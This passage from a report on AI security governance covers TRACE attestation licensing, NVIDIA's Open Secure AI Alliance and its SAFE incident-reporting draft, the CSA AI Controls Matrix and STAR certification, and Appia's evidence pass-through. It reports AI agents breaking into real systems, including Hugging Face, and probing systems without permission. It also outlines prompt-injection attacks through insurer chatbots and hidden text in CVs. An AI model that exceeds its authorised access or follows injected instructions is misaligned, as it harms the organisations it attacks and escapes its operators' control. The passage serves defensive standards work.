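| SPDX or CycloneDX | Details of the model | Linux Foundation or OWASP |

TRACE uses these formats but is not itself an IETF standard. The formats should make TRACE easier to add to products that already support them, but changes to the drafts could require changes to TRACE. Version 0.1 also carries a warning that later versions may be incompatible. The Linux Foundation calls the evidence portable, but according to Siddique's plans, cMCP does not yet conform to the IETF attestation standards that would let its records work across different programs.

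A separate IETF draft warns that the attestation architecture also relies on customers to understand the results, apply a policy to them and trust a verifier, which may be a serious obstacle to adoption. The hospital in the example would need to know the correct measurement for every new version of cMCP, or pay someone who did.

### Licences and patents

The OMS software is under the Apache License 2.0, whose patent licence covers contributions to that software, so a firm that writes its own signing program from the specification can't rely on it. TRACE offered less patent protection when it appeared in June, because its text was under CC BY 4.0, which excludes patents, and cMCP is under the MIT licence, which has no express patent grant. In its August announcement, the Linux Foundation promised vendor-neutral governance but didn't mention patents.

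A specification licence can close this gap. The Linux Foundation's usual one is the Joint Development Foundation's *Community Specification License 1.0* (2020), which SPDX uses for version 3. According to SLSA's *License* page, it also applies to newer contributions to SLSA, one of TRACE's components. The licence covers only projects that adopt it, so prospective implementers of OMS or TRACE need to check for it in the specification's own repository or charter.

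Under this licence, a contributor's patent promise begins on the day of the contribution, whereas at OASIS it begins only when the board approves a Project Specification. This licence's promise covers the contribution and the rest of the draft as it stands that day, within the project's scope, and later extends to the approved version. Contributors can exclude patents, but they must identify them publicly, usually within 45 days.

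For example, if Intel added a section to such a draft on 1 March, it would have until 15 April to exclude patents on that section. After 15 April, it could exclude only patents it had no chance to exclude earlier, such as those on newer sections, and only until the project approved the specification. It could not exclude patents on text that had been in the draft for more than 45 days when it contributed. A company that joins late therefore needs its lawyers to read the whole draft before its engineers contribute anything.

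The promise binds contributors, the companies they control and anyone who later buys the patents. A contributor that leaves must still keep the promises it has already made. Implementers can accept the licence by including it with their code or documentation. In return, they license their own essential patents to everyone else who has accepted it, and they lose their licence if they sue another implementer first.

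A company that has neither contributed nor accepted the licence has made no promise, and the licence expressly gives no assurance about such companies. The licence's promise also excludes techniques that a specification refers to but does not describe in detail. This exclusion would matter more for TRACE than for most specifications, because much of TRACE consists of references to other documents. Even if AMD and Intel both contributed under this licence, their promises might not cover patents on the IETF's formats or on how their processors produce attestations. Implementers of TRACE would have to check the terms of each component separately.

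The project's host also matters. The June version was meant to go to the Agentic AI Foundation, another Linux Foundation body. In August, the Linux Foundation and TII announced that CoSAI would host the technical work, which could have brought it under OASIS's rules. But Infosecurity Magazine later learned that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had removed every mention of CoSAI from their statements. Until TRACE has a settled host and published terms, it is more accurate to call it "open" than "royalty-free".

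### Whether TRACE favours the chipmakers' customers

AMD and Intel gain if customers demand evidence that only certain processors can produce. TRACE version 0.1 supports TEEs from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, and the next version is planned to support more graphics processors. It has no entry for Arm, whose designs other chipmakers use. The developers also have commercial ties. AMD published *From Risk to Resilience* (2026), a joint marketing paper with OPAQUE, four months before TRACE appeared. In Intel Capital's *OPAQUE Raises $24M Series B at $300M Valuation*, TII's chief executive calls the institute both an investor in OPAQUE and a partner.

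The developers can point out that NVIDIA's hardware is on the list although NVIDIA is not among the named founders, and that TII has invited other chipmakers to review the specification. Customers don't have to buy the hardware either. Siddique reports successful checks of genuine attestations from machines that small firms can rent in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The program also runs without special hardware, but this is a weak reply because the operator could then alter cMCP, and the customer would again have to trust the operator's word.

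An alternative is the IETF draft *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, in which the operator signs records of an agent's actions and an outside custodian keeps them. That would stop the operator from changing its records later, but not from submitting false ones. Hardware attestation makes false records harder to produce, so TRACE depends on particular chips mostly because of what it tries to prove.

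OPAQUE's own position is a better reason for concern. Siddique proposes that the format be free, but that a commercial business would be the authority that vouches for the evidence at scale. The comparison is with website certificates, which use an open format but come from many competing authorities. Siddique concedes that a commercial authority could concentrate power again and that a format tends to drift towards the needs of its largest implementer.

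For now, that implementer is probably OPAQUE. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads of TRACE's software within ten weeks, but automated systems can download the same package many times, so the figure doesn't show how many companies use it. Neutral governance would mean more if another chipmaker could add its hardware, or a rival verification service could be accepted, without OPAQUE's consent.

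## The Open Secure AI Alliance: a company's initiative moves to a neutral host

The Open Secure AI Alliance is a consortium that develops and shares open tools for securing software and AI agents. NVIDIA launched it on 27 July 2026 and handed it to the Linux Foundation about five weeks later. The foundation promised neutral governance, as it did with TRACE, but the value of that promise depends on written rules about who makes decisions, who pays and what contributors give up.

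### From launch to 120 members

Six days before the launch, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The Stack also connects the launch with the release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI that came close to the best models available. Kimi K3 is open-weight, so anyone can download, run and modify its weights.

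NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* describes the alliance's mission as ensuring that defenders everywhere have advanced open tools they can trust and control. The alliance builds on the work of OpenSSF and on Akrites, a project the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June. Akrites provides a shared team for responding to security incidents in important open source software, and a single process for disclosing flaws in it.

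Reports differ on how many organisations founded the alliance. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) lists 37, including the foundation itself and NVIDIA. StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches with 35 Members* gives 35, Muncaster's *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (2026) nearly 40, and Linuxiac's *NVIDIA and Linux Foundation Form Open Secure AI Alliance* "more than 40". SiliconANGLE's August article gives roughly two dozen, probably by mistake, because its launch report, *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026), named 13 founders and mentioned almost two dozen more.

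By 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. NVIDIA has since added the later members to its launch announcement, which now lists 122 organisations as inaugural partners. Amazon is on the list, although it joined eight days after the launch. The fast growth is weak evidence of commitment, because the announcements set out no membership fees or obligations.

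### Code, and what could become a specification

Most of the contributions are programs and models that a security team can download and use. Microsoft's PyRIT automates red teaming, and its RAMPART turns the results into tests that run again whenever the software changes. NVIDIA's OpenShell limits what an agent can see and do. Uber's ADR reconstructs an agent's activity, from the prompt through its reasoning and tool calls to the outcome, and NVIDIA reports that Uber uses it on more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. Other contributions are at an earlier stage. CrowdStrike is still adapting an NVIDIA model to write queries for security investigations, and reports 96% accuracy in internal tests.

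None of these programs needs a specification, because Uber can use ADR whether or not anyone else does. A few other contributions do need one, because programs from separate companies have to interpret them the same way.

| Contribution | Member | What the programs have to agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Cross App Access | Okta | How an agent connects securely to a company's applications |
| Cedar | Amazon | How to write the rules on what an agent may do |
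| SPIFFE | HPE, one of several contributors | How a program proves its identity |
| Safetensors | Hugging Face | How to store a model's weights in a file |

Safetensors files cannot carry hidden code that runs when someone loads them, but users still need a signature to tell whether anyone has altered the weights. If two programs interpreted the same Cedar rule differently, one might release records that the other withheld. NVIDIA's announcements and the alliance's website do not mention patents, so a company writing its own program to read Cedar rules could not tell from them whether Amazon or anyone else might charge it royalties.

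"Contribution" is also a loose term here, because the list is closer to a catalogue of members' open projects than to a body of work that the alliance controls. Cisco's entry includes Project CodeGuard, which it had already given to CoSAI. Hugging Face offered Safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation, another Linux Foundation body, and SPIFFE was established before the alliance existed. SpaceXAI has released a coding agent but only plans to release the weights of its Grok models. Each project has its own terms, such as the Apache License 2.0 for Shieldstral, a Mistral model that classifies content as safe or unsafe.

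### SAFE: reports of agents that go wrong

The alliance's first proposal of its own is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a system for reporting security incidents that involve AI. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat drafted it with other members. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened the draft for public comment on 4 August and said it was not a finished specification. Anyone can propose changes on GitHub.

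Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes three kinds of incident that members would agree to report: an AI system entering or exploiting someone else's system without authorisation, a breach of confidential information, and an agent continuing to probe a live system after its operator suspects that the agent lacks permission. Members would also report certain near misses.

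For example, suppose a software company tests whether an agent can find security flaws in a copy of an online shop. A configuration error leaves the test machine connected to the internet, and the agent breaks into the real shop. (Anthropic disclosed a similar error on 31 July, after three of its models had attacked real targets, as SiliconANGLE reported.) Under the draft, the company would have to do the following:

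| Deadline | Action |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tell the shop |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a first report in confidence |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
| 90 days | Provide an update on what it has fixed |

The company would have to report the incident even though the agent had believed the shop was a simulation. That belief might explain what happened, but according to the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable."

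The company would also have to preserve the evidence. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* lists prompts, tool calls, logs, settings, credentials, records of human approvals, and the versions of the model and its safeguards. The harness is the software that runs an agent and connects it to its tools. Justin Boitano of NVIDIA compared it to an aircraft's flight recorder. Investigators who can read the harness's records can work out which control failed.

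SAFE would then look for recurring failures. The review would cover the whole system, including the people who operated it and any supplier whose actions had undermined a control. In the example, a cloud provider might have changed a network setting the company relied on. If several members reported assuming that their test machines were isolated, SAFE could recommend blocking all outgoing connections by default, allowing only listed targets, or having someone independent check the isolation. The draft's other suggestions include stopping an agent automatically when the limits of its task are unclear.

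SAFE could also publish such a recommendation as a reusable test. Before each run, a small program might try to reach the internet from inside the test environment and cancel the run if it connected. Two companies using that program could get comparable results, which they would not get from advice to "isolate test environments". The draft also mentions detection rules and policies that other programs can read. These are the parts of SAFE most likely to need a specification, and therefore patent promises.

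Existing reporting channels are poorly suited to agents' mistakes. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who points out that when a model uses access it should not have had, there is no patch to issue and no vulnerability to number. Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable reports. An agent that tests a boundary and fails does no damage, so its operator has little reason to tell anyone, even though another company running a similar agent would benefit from knowing.

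### Why a company might not report

Even a confidential report is a company's written admission that its agent broke into someone else's system. The victim, a regulator or a shareholder might want to see it. Axios notes that SAFE has no formal safe harbour, which would legally protect companies that report damaging facts about themselves. The draft would also let governments take part as observers without control, so companies will want to know what the observers can read.

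NVIDIA and the Linux Foundation both present NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as the model, but pilots have a stronger incentive to report than the alliance can offer. The US aviation regulator usually spares them a fine or suspension for an unintentional violation if they report it to NASA within ten days. A private alliance cannot promise such leniency on behalf of courts or regulators. The comparison with flight recorders comes from crash investigation, a different part of aviation where governments can compel people to hand over evidence.

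The alliance is relying on the security industry's existing habit of sharing information about attackers. Julien Soriano, a deputy head of security at NVIDIA, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". That is encouraging, but companies usually share information about attacks by others. Under SAFE, they would report damage done by their own agents, and the support Soriano describes came before any company had to do so.

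Kevin Kirkwood, the head of security at Exabeam, told Muncaster that the industry needs agreed rules on liability for agents that exceed their instructions. SAFE does not address liability because the Linux Foundation wants it to focus on learning rather than blame. That makes sense for analyzing incidents, but a company's lawyers will have to assess the legal risk of reporting an incident without knowing who would be liable for it.

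Membership is also a limit, because OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models caused the best-known incidents of the summer, had not joined when the draft appeared. If SAFE had existed in July, Hugging Face, as the victim, could have reported the break-in, but no agreement would have obliged OpenAI to submit its agents' prompts and logs. Those would have been the most useful evidence of which controls had failed at the start.

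### Open models and the missing laboratories

Google has not joined either. Muncaster found no clear reason at the time for the three companies' absence, but The Stack later reported Anthropic's reason. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was concerned that people would turn open-weight models into weapons, and he called for mandatory safety testing of all AI models.

The alliance produces tools for such models, and NVIDIA's announcement also asks policymakers to avoid blanket restrictions on them. Muncaster reported that the Trump administration was considering at the time whether to restrict access to Chinese ones. John Strand, owner of the security firm Black Hills Information Security, sees a wider pattern of new AI security groups trying to set industry standards before governments legislate. Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* observes that they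 are already too late to do so in Europe.

NVIDIA argues for open models mainly by citing Hugging Face's response to the break-in. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with closed AI tools, but their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the analysis. It then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. The model helped Hugging Face analyse more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions and contain the attack.

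The Linux Foundation adds that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need equally capable models. Outsiders can examine only open models for flaws, so a closed model's failures may go unnoticed. If only a few closed models are in use, each becomes a single point of failure.

Gene Moody of the software company Action1 replied that once a model runs on someone's own computer, its safety controls are only another layer of software. A skilled user can modify them, remove them or train the model to ignore them. The Linux Foundation concedes that no developer can control weights after their release, and that modified versions can be difficult to trace. NVIDIA answers that determined attackers also find ways to exploit closed models. It also cites an evaluation by Cognition, a member that makes coding agents, which found that further training can reduce the risks of models built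 on open ones. However, attackers can also use further training to make a model more dangerous.

The Hugging Face case shows that defenders sometimes need a model that won't refuse to examine an attack. The makers of closed models could offer one to security teams whose identity they have checked. But Hugging Face would then have depended on a supplier's approval in the middle of an emergency, and one possible supplier was OpenAI, whose own models were carrying out the attack. NVIDIA's argument is strong for that kind of emergency. It is weaker as a case for releasing every frontier model, because the same release also equips attackers who had no comparable model before.

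Both sides have money at stake. NVIDIA sells the chips that firms use to run open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models.

Much of the alliance's work does not depend on who is right about open models. OpenShell and Cedar restrict an agent from outside, and the SAFE draft would apply equally to open and closed systems. Anthropic could report incidents to SAFE and oppose the release of powerful weights without contradicting itself. But placing SAFE inside an alliance that campaigns for open models may have made it harder to recruit the companies whose reports would be most valuable.

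The three missing companies have worked with others on security. All were founding sponsors of CoSAI, and they were among the funders of $12.5 million in grants for open source security that the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in March 2026. Eight of CoSAI's 14 founding sponsors, including Microsoft, IBM and NVIDIA, are on NVIDIA's list of alliance partners. Meta and AMD are not on the list, though Meta had signed an open letter in favour of open-weight models the week before the launch.

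### What the move to the Linux Foundation changed

The other main criticism at launch was that the alliance had no charter, board, workstreams or schedule. Some of this criticism came from the Cloud Security Alliance, which had an interest in how the new alliance was received because it runs competing frameworks, including its own list of AI controls. But anyone could check whether documents such as a charter existed.

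Virtualization & Cloud Review dates the announcement of the move to 2 September, and the Linux Foundation (2026) repeated it in a press release on 14 September. The foundation was already one of the original partners and had hosted the consultation on SAFE since early August.

By September, the alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, named the Linux Foundation as host, linked to the foundation's general policies and let organisations enrol through the foundation's membership system. SAFE was the only proposal open for comment. The page set out no charter, board, fees or voting rules, and no common licence for contributions. Until the alliance publishes such rules, it is unclear how much the move has changed its governance.

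A company thinking of joining CoSAI can look up its dues, voting rules and patent terms, but it could not do so for the alliance. *The Open Source Security Foundation Charter* (2023), which governs OpenSSF, another Linux Foundation project, gives some idea of what the missing document might contain. Under that charter, a governing board guides the organisation, each technical project has its own charter, and anyone may take part in the technical work without being a member. On similar terms, a small firm could help write SAFE's tests without paying, although a board would still direct the alliance as a whole. The Linux Foundation does not impose one set of rules on all its projects, so the alliance could choose different terms.

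The patent terms are just as unsettled. SAFE's working group could adopt the Community Specification License. Without that license or a similar one, a company that wrote its own program to read SAFE's policies would have no patent promise from the alliance's members.

The new host is neutral between competing vendors, but it supports open models. On the day of the launch, it published its own case for open weights and urged policymakers to treat them as a defensive asset. The move might therefore make the alliance easier for NVIDIA's rivals to join, but it would not change Anthropic's objection.

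NVIDIA's technical influence also does not depend on who hosts the alliance. Cisco's DefenseClaw, a program for controlling agents, runs on top of OpenShell. Okta's examples show agents connecting to company applications from inside OpenShell, and CrowdStrike is adapting one of NVIDIA's models. Companies that adopt these tools together will also adopt NVIDIA's software, whatever voting rules the alliance eventually writes. On its website, the alliance promises defences that keep working when a customer changes vendors. Running DefenseClaw on another company's runtime would be one way to test that promise.

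## The Cloud Security Alliance and the Appia Foundation: checking that a firm complies

Anyone can download the OWASP AI Exchange, but a bank buying a chatbot can't tell from the guide whether the supplier follows it. Someone has to examine the supplier's systems and records, which takes time even though the standard is free. Nemko Digital (2026), part of a group that tests and certifies products, compares the problem with electrical safety. Buyers rely on a safety mark because someone has tested the product against published standards, and AI has lacked an equivalent.

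Two consortia are trying to provide a way to check that a firm complies with a standard. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, publishes a list of controls and runs a certification programme based on it. It has criticised the Open Secure AI Alliance for lacking a charter. The Appia Foundation, which began in June 2026, is writing criteria for assessing AI systems and wants customers to be able to reuse their suppliers' existing assessment results.

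### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance published its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025 and version 1.1 in June 2026. According to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026), the current version has 247 controls in 18 domains, four more controls than the first version. The matrix extends the Alliance's older Cloud Controls Matrix, which has 197 controls in 17 domains. Of the about 50 added controls, 13 are in a domain called Model Security, which covers threats such as poisoned models, prompt injection and the theft of weights.

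About four-fifths of the matrix therefore covers general cloud security, such as data-centre access, encryption keys and staff vetting. This is sensible, because a stolen password is often enough to reach a model's weights.

The matrix is a spreadsheet that records, for each control, who is responsible for it, which part of the system and stage of a model's life it covers, and which threats it addresses. The Alliance distinguishes five roles: model providers, cloud providers, application providers, customers, and "orchestrated service providers", which run platforms that connect models to a company's systems. A firm selects the controls that apply to its role. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026), the accompanying material is more important than the four extra controls. This material includes a 320-question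 questionnaire and guidelines for implementing and auditing the controls.

### One control, from requirement to evidence

Control A&A-02 reads, in full: "Conduct independent audit and assurance assessments according to relevant standards at least annually." The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) recommend that the firm use qualified assessors who know about AI and are independent of the teams that build and run the system. The firm should also agree the scope with them, include simulated attacks where these make sense, and record the methods and findings. It should repeat the assessment after any significant change, even if a year has not passed.

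Suppose a firm sells an AI assistant that answers questions from an insurer's customers. It hires a testing company, which uses prompt injection to make the assistant reveal other people's policies. The firm fixes the flaw and has the testers try again. It can then answer "yes" to the question about independent assessments and cite the testers' report.

An auditor would want to see the dated report, its scope and the record of the repair. If the testers had examined only the firm's website, or if the latest report was 14 months old, the firm would not meet the control. Another control, A&A-06, requires a plan for correcting the problems an audit finds.

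The auditor still has to use judgement. The control doesn't define which standards are "relevant", and a firm might argue that its internal audit department is independent enough. Two competent auditors could therefore disagree about the same firm. Some of the Alliance's instructions to auditors are more concrete. For the control on legal requirements, its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* direct auditors to the licences for training data and the contracts with data suppliers.

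### What the mappings measure

Many firms already follow other frameworks, so the Alliance has compared its controls with five of them. ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation directs its work with AI. AIC4 is a catalogue for AI cloud services from BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, and AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents. Bregkou gives the results as follows:

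| Framework | Controls it covers | Controls it partly covers | Controls it lacks | The Alliance's rating of the alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4 | 210 | 34 | 3 | Highest |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 | High |
| AIUC-1 | 70 | 73 | 104 | High |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 | Moderate |
| NIST's AI risk framework and its generative AI profile | 18 | 119 | 110 | Lower |

On paper, a firm that meets ISO/IEC 42001 would thus have more to do on up to 102 of the 247 controls. The real number could be higher, because a broad ISO requirement may nominally cover a narrow control even though no ISO auditor has checked that detail. Bregkou describes the ISO standard's control objectives as "high-level".

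The comparison also counts only the Alliance's controls that have a counterpart in the AI Act, not the Act's obligations that have a counterpart in the matrix. A firm could therefore meet all 247 controls and still miss a legal duty that the matrix omits.

AIUC-1 lacks more of the controls than the AI Act does but gets a higher rating, so the ratings don't follow directly from the counts either. Bregkou attributes this to AIUC-1 deliberately leaving 97 of the 104 missing controls, on matters such as physical security and staffing, to other certifications. The remaining seven concern AI itself. They include a bill of materials for the service and safe formats for storing models, which Safetensors was designed to provide.

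### Free to read, but not to resell

The matrix is free to download and use within a firm. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *CCM & AICM Licensing FAQ* (2026), the Alliance sells licences for commercial and customised uses. For the parent matrix, the Alliance's *Cloud Controls Matrix (CCM)* page requires a licence to build the controls into a product, use them in consulting projects or adapt them. It is unclear whether a firm needs a licence to rewrite a few controls for its own staff, because this is both an internal use and an adaptation.

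These terms are much stricter than those of CoSAI and the AI Exchange, which both let a consultant reuse their text in a paid report. The same consultant would have to pay the Alliance before building a compliance tool around its 247 controls. The restriction does help keep the controls consistent, because if every consultant could change the wording, two suppliers might both claim to meet A&A-02 and mean different things. But the Alliance could prevent that by controlling only the use of its name, as many open source projects do, so it probably also uses the licence to raise money.

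### STAR for AI

STAR for AI is the Alliance's programme for showing that an AI service meets the controls. Participants appear in a public registry, where buyers can look up their level and read the documents they submitted. The table combines the requirements in the Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* with the prices in its *Submit to the STAR Registry*.

| Level | What the firm does | Who checks it | The Alliance's fee |
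|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, self-assessment | Completes the questionnaire | Nobody outside the firm | None listed |
| Level 1, Valid-AI-ted | Submits the questionnaire for automated scoring | The Alliance's software | $595; free for corporate members |
| Level 2, certification | Extends an ISO/IEC 27001 or 42001 certification, or both, to the matrix | A certification body | €600–12,000 |
| Level 2, attestation | Extends a SOC 2 report to the matrix | An assessment firm | $650–13,300 |

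ISO/IEC 27001 is the counterpart of 42001 for information security in general. A SOC 2 report, common among American cloud companies, contains an assessor's opinion on a company's controls. Every Level 2 route also requires the firm to pass the Valid-AI-ted check, which presumably adds $595 to the cost for non-members.

The Level 2 fee depends on how many employees work within the scope of the registration. A firm with 20 such employees pays €1,200 for a certificate, and one with 100 pays €3,600. Corporate members get 20% off, and the Alliance reduces the fee for firms in poorer countries, but a firm cannot combine the two discounts. The price list has no separate rates for STAR for AI and the older cloud programme, so the same rates appear to apply to both. Firms pay the auditor separately.

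The requirements for Level 2 have changed since it opened on 20 November 2025. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025), a firm at first needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed questionnaire and a Valid-AI-ted score. An outside auditor therefore confirmed that the firm had a management system for AI, but only software assessed its answers on the security controls in the Alliance's matrix. Under the current rules, the auditor must cover the matrix too.

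The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) named Microsoft and Zendesk as the first two companies at Level 2, both under the original rules. BriefGlance's *Andesite AI Secures Cloud Security Alliance AI-STAR Level 2 Certification* reports that the security company Andesite became the third on 28 January 2026. The Alliance's overview, *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*, doesn't give a total for either level. Three companies in ten weeks was a slow start, although an audit takes months to arrange.

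Buyers should also check which certificate a registry entry contains, because the registry displays certificates from other programmes, including AIUC-1 and plain ISO/IEC 42001. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Anthropic, Sierra and Zendesk had posted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates there by October 2025, before Level 2 existed.

### How far to trust a self-assessment

A firm that completes the questionnaire assesses itself. Under the Alliance's 2025 guidance, it may answer "yes" for a control with minor gaps if it documents the gaps and gives a plan and a date for closing them. That is reasonable for a reader who studies the whole document, but a purchasing department that only counts the "yes" answers will overestimate the firm's security.

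The Valid-AI-ted badge doesn't solve this, because the software scores the firm's answers for completeness, clarity and the maturity of its governance. It can detect that a firm has not explained how it protects its model weights, but it can't check whether an explanation is true. Non-members get up to ten scoring attempts a year, with detailed feedback after each. When the Alliance introduced the service for cloud questionnaires, its *Valid-AI-ted* article offered members unlimited attempts. A firm could use the feedback to find real weaknesses, but it could also use it just to improve its wording until it passed.

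Self-assessment is still better than nothing, mainly because the answers are public. Employees, competitors and former customers can read them, and a customer who suffers a loss can compare them with what happened. A buyer can also follow up on a specific answer. Self-assessment may be enough for a tool that drafts marketing slogans, but a buyer has good reason to insist on an outside audit for an agent that can make payments.

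Audits are also limited because an auditor examines only a sample of records over a limited period, and an AI supplier may replace its model several times before the next yearly visit. The Alliance hopes eventually to collect evidence continuously from suppliers' systems, so that buyers can see a supplier's status each day.

### The Appia Foundation

The Linux Foundation (2026) launched the Appia Foundation on 17 June 2026 as part of the Joint Development Foundation, the body that submitted SPDX to ISO. Appia began with 13 members. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Arm supply models or computing. Siemens, Schneider Electric, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Ericsson and Mastercard use AI in their products and services. Nemko tests and certifies AI systems, Naaia sells compliance software, and Armilla AI insures AI risks.

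Appia covers trustworthy AI in general, including security. It plans to turn standards such as ISO/IEC's into criteria that an assessor can check. One layer of its specifications sets out the requirements, and the other explains how to evaluate whether a system meets them. According to Nemko Digital, the specifications must also specify exactly which part of a system a piece of evidence refers to and which company is responsible for that part.

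The Appia Foundation has three classes of membership: steering, general and contributor. According to the foundation, general members help direct all of its work, while contributors take part in particular workstreams. Members write the specifications in working groups open to all members. The foundation plans an advisory board for academics, governments and civil society.

The specifications are free for anyone to use, but they may refer to ISO/IEC standards that a firm has to buy. The foundation's public answers on free use don't mention patents, which could matter if a specification requires a particular testing method. The foundation stresses that meeting its criteria is "a technical result, not a legal status", so a regulator doesn't have to accept it.

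The foundation published a white paper at the launch, while its members were still drafting the specifications. According to Nemko Digital's schedule, a fuller white paper and the detailed specifications were due in August 2026. A supplier that mentions Appia in a sales document should therefore be able to name the specification and version that an assessor used.

### Inheriting a supplier's evidence

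Appia's most useful idea for small firms is "evidence pass-through". Once a provider has shown that its part of a system meets the criteria, companies that build on that part can rely on the same evidence instead of repeating the work.

Suppose a company with 12 employees sells a tool that summarises job applications. It rents a language model from a large provider, and a hospital wants to know whether the tool is secure. The company could divide the hospital's questions like this:

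| The hospital's question | Who controls the answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone steal or alter the model's weights? | The provider | Inherited |
| Did anyone check the training data for poisoning? | The provider | Inherited |
| Can an applicant hide instructions in a CV? | Both | The provider's tests of the model and the company's tests of the tool |
| Who can read the applications? | The company | Its own |
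| Which hospital systems can the tool reach? | The company and the hospital | Their own settings |

Without inheritance, the company could not answer the first two questions, because no large provider is likely to let a 12-person customer inspect its training data. Inheritance also saves the company effort, but it still has to do the work in the last three rows.

The third row is the hardest. The provider may have shown that its model usually ignores instructions hidden in documents. But the company's tool might convert each CV to plain text first, which would make white text on a white background look like any other sentence. Two parts that each passed their own tests can still be unsafe together, and only a test of the finished tool would show that.

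The evidence also has to match the model in use. If the provider assessed version 3 and then switches the company to version 4, or if the company fine-tunes the model, the old results may no longer hold. A bill of materials that identifies the exact version would help the hospital notice such a mismatch.

A more serious weakness is that companies also pass on an assessor's errors. If an assessor wrongly concludes that a popular model's weights are safe, thousands of companies may repeat that conclusion to their customers, who will seem to have many independent assurances even though all of them depend on the same assessment.

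The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix divides responsibility among suppliers in a similar way. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tell auditors to confirm that a customer's procurement policies and contracts state what audits its vendors must undergo. A large bank can negotiate such a clause, but a 12-person company usually has to accept the provider's standard contract. The smaller company benefits more if the provider publishes its evidence once, in a common format, for everybody.

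### Who earns from the checking

The Cloud Security Alliance writes the controls, licenses them, sells training and collects a fee for each certificate. It says the certificate fees fund the STAR programme. The fees give it a reason to want many certificates issued, and not to make them too hard to obtain. It also gains if buyers come to regard a certificate as necessary, whether or not certification makes anyone safer.

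There are several safeguards. The controls are public, so outsiders can judge whether they are too weak. At Level 2, an outside body conducts the audit. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Submission Guide* (2026) requires the auditor to submit a certification to the registry, which makes it harder for a firm to exaggerate the result. Accreditation bodies check the certifiers. India's NABCB, for example, has a checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), which includes the requirements of ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for organisations that certify AI management systems.

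These safeguards are useful but incomplete. The audited firm normally chooses and pays its auditor, who would like to keep the client. Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 covers the ISO standard, not the matrix, which the Alliance added. The conflict of interest is clearest for Valid-AI-ted, because the Alliance sells the check, sets the passing score and awards the badge, with no outside auditor. Publishing the share of submissions that fail would be an easy way for the Alliance to show how selective the badge is.

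Appia's members have conflicting interests. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are helping to write criteria for systems like theirs, so they have reason to prefer criteria they already meet. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says the company wants third parties to check conformity and produce clearer, more reusable evidence. Nemko has the opposite incentive, because demanding criteria mean more work for assessors like Nemko. It expects the specifications to strengthen every part of its digital business.

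The insurer Armilla is a helpful addition to this group. It argues that underwriting depends on credible, comparable and independently governed evidence. If it insures a firm based on a worthless assessment, it may have to pay the claim, so it has a financial reason to object to lax criteria. The model providers and assessors do not share that reason. But Armilla is one of 13 members, and none of the founders represents the job applicants and borrowers whom Craig Shank, the foundation's executive director, mentioned at the launch.

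For now, Appia writes only criteria, and others may build certification schemes on them. Its Steering Committee has left open whether the foundation will develop or own schemes itself. If Appia does so and charges for them, it will need the same safeguards as the Cloud Security Alliance.

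## What formal standing adds: ETSI, the EU AI Act standards and NIST

A certificate from the Cloud Security Alliance may persuade customers, but regulators don't have to accept it. Formal standards can offer more, though not all of them have legal force. ETSI published a European standard on AI security in December 2025, and CEN and CENELEC are drafting another, prEN 18282, to support the EU AI Act. Of the two, only prEN 18282 is on course to give firms that follow it a legal presumption that they comply with the Act. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes frameworks that anyone may copy and that other groups build on.

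### How a British code became a European standard

ETSI EN 304 223 started as British government policy. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) builds on guidelines that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in November 2023. The government consulted on a draft in 2024 and received 123 responses, according to NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*. 80% of respondents supported the approach and 11% opposed it. The code was voluntary, and the government planned to submit it to ETSI as the basis for a global standard.

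| Date | Step | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2025 | Code of practice | UK government |
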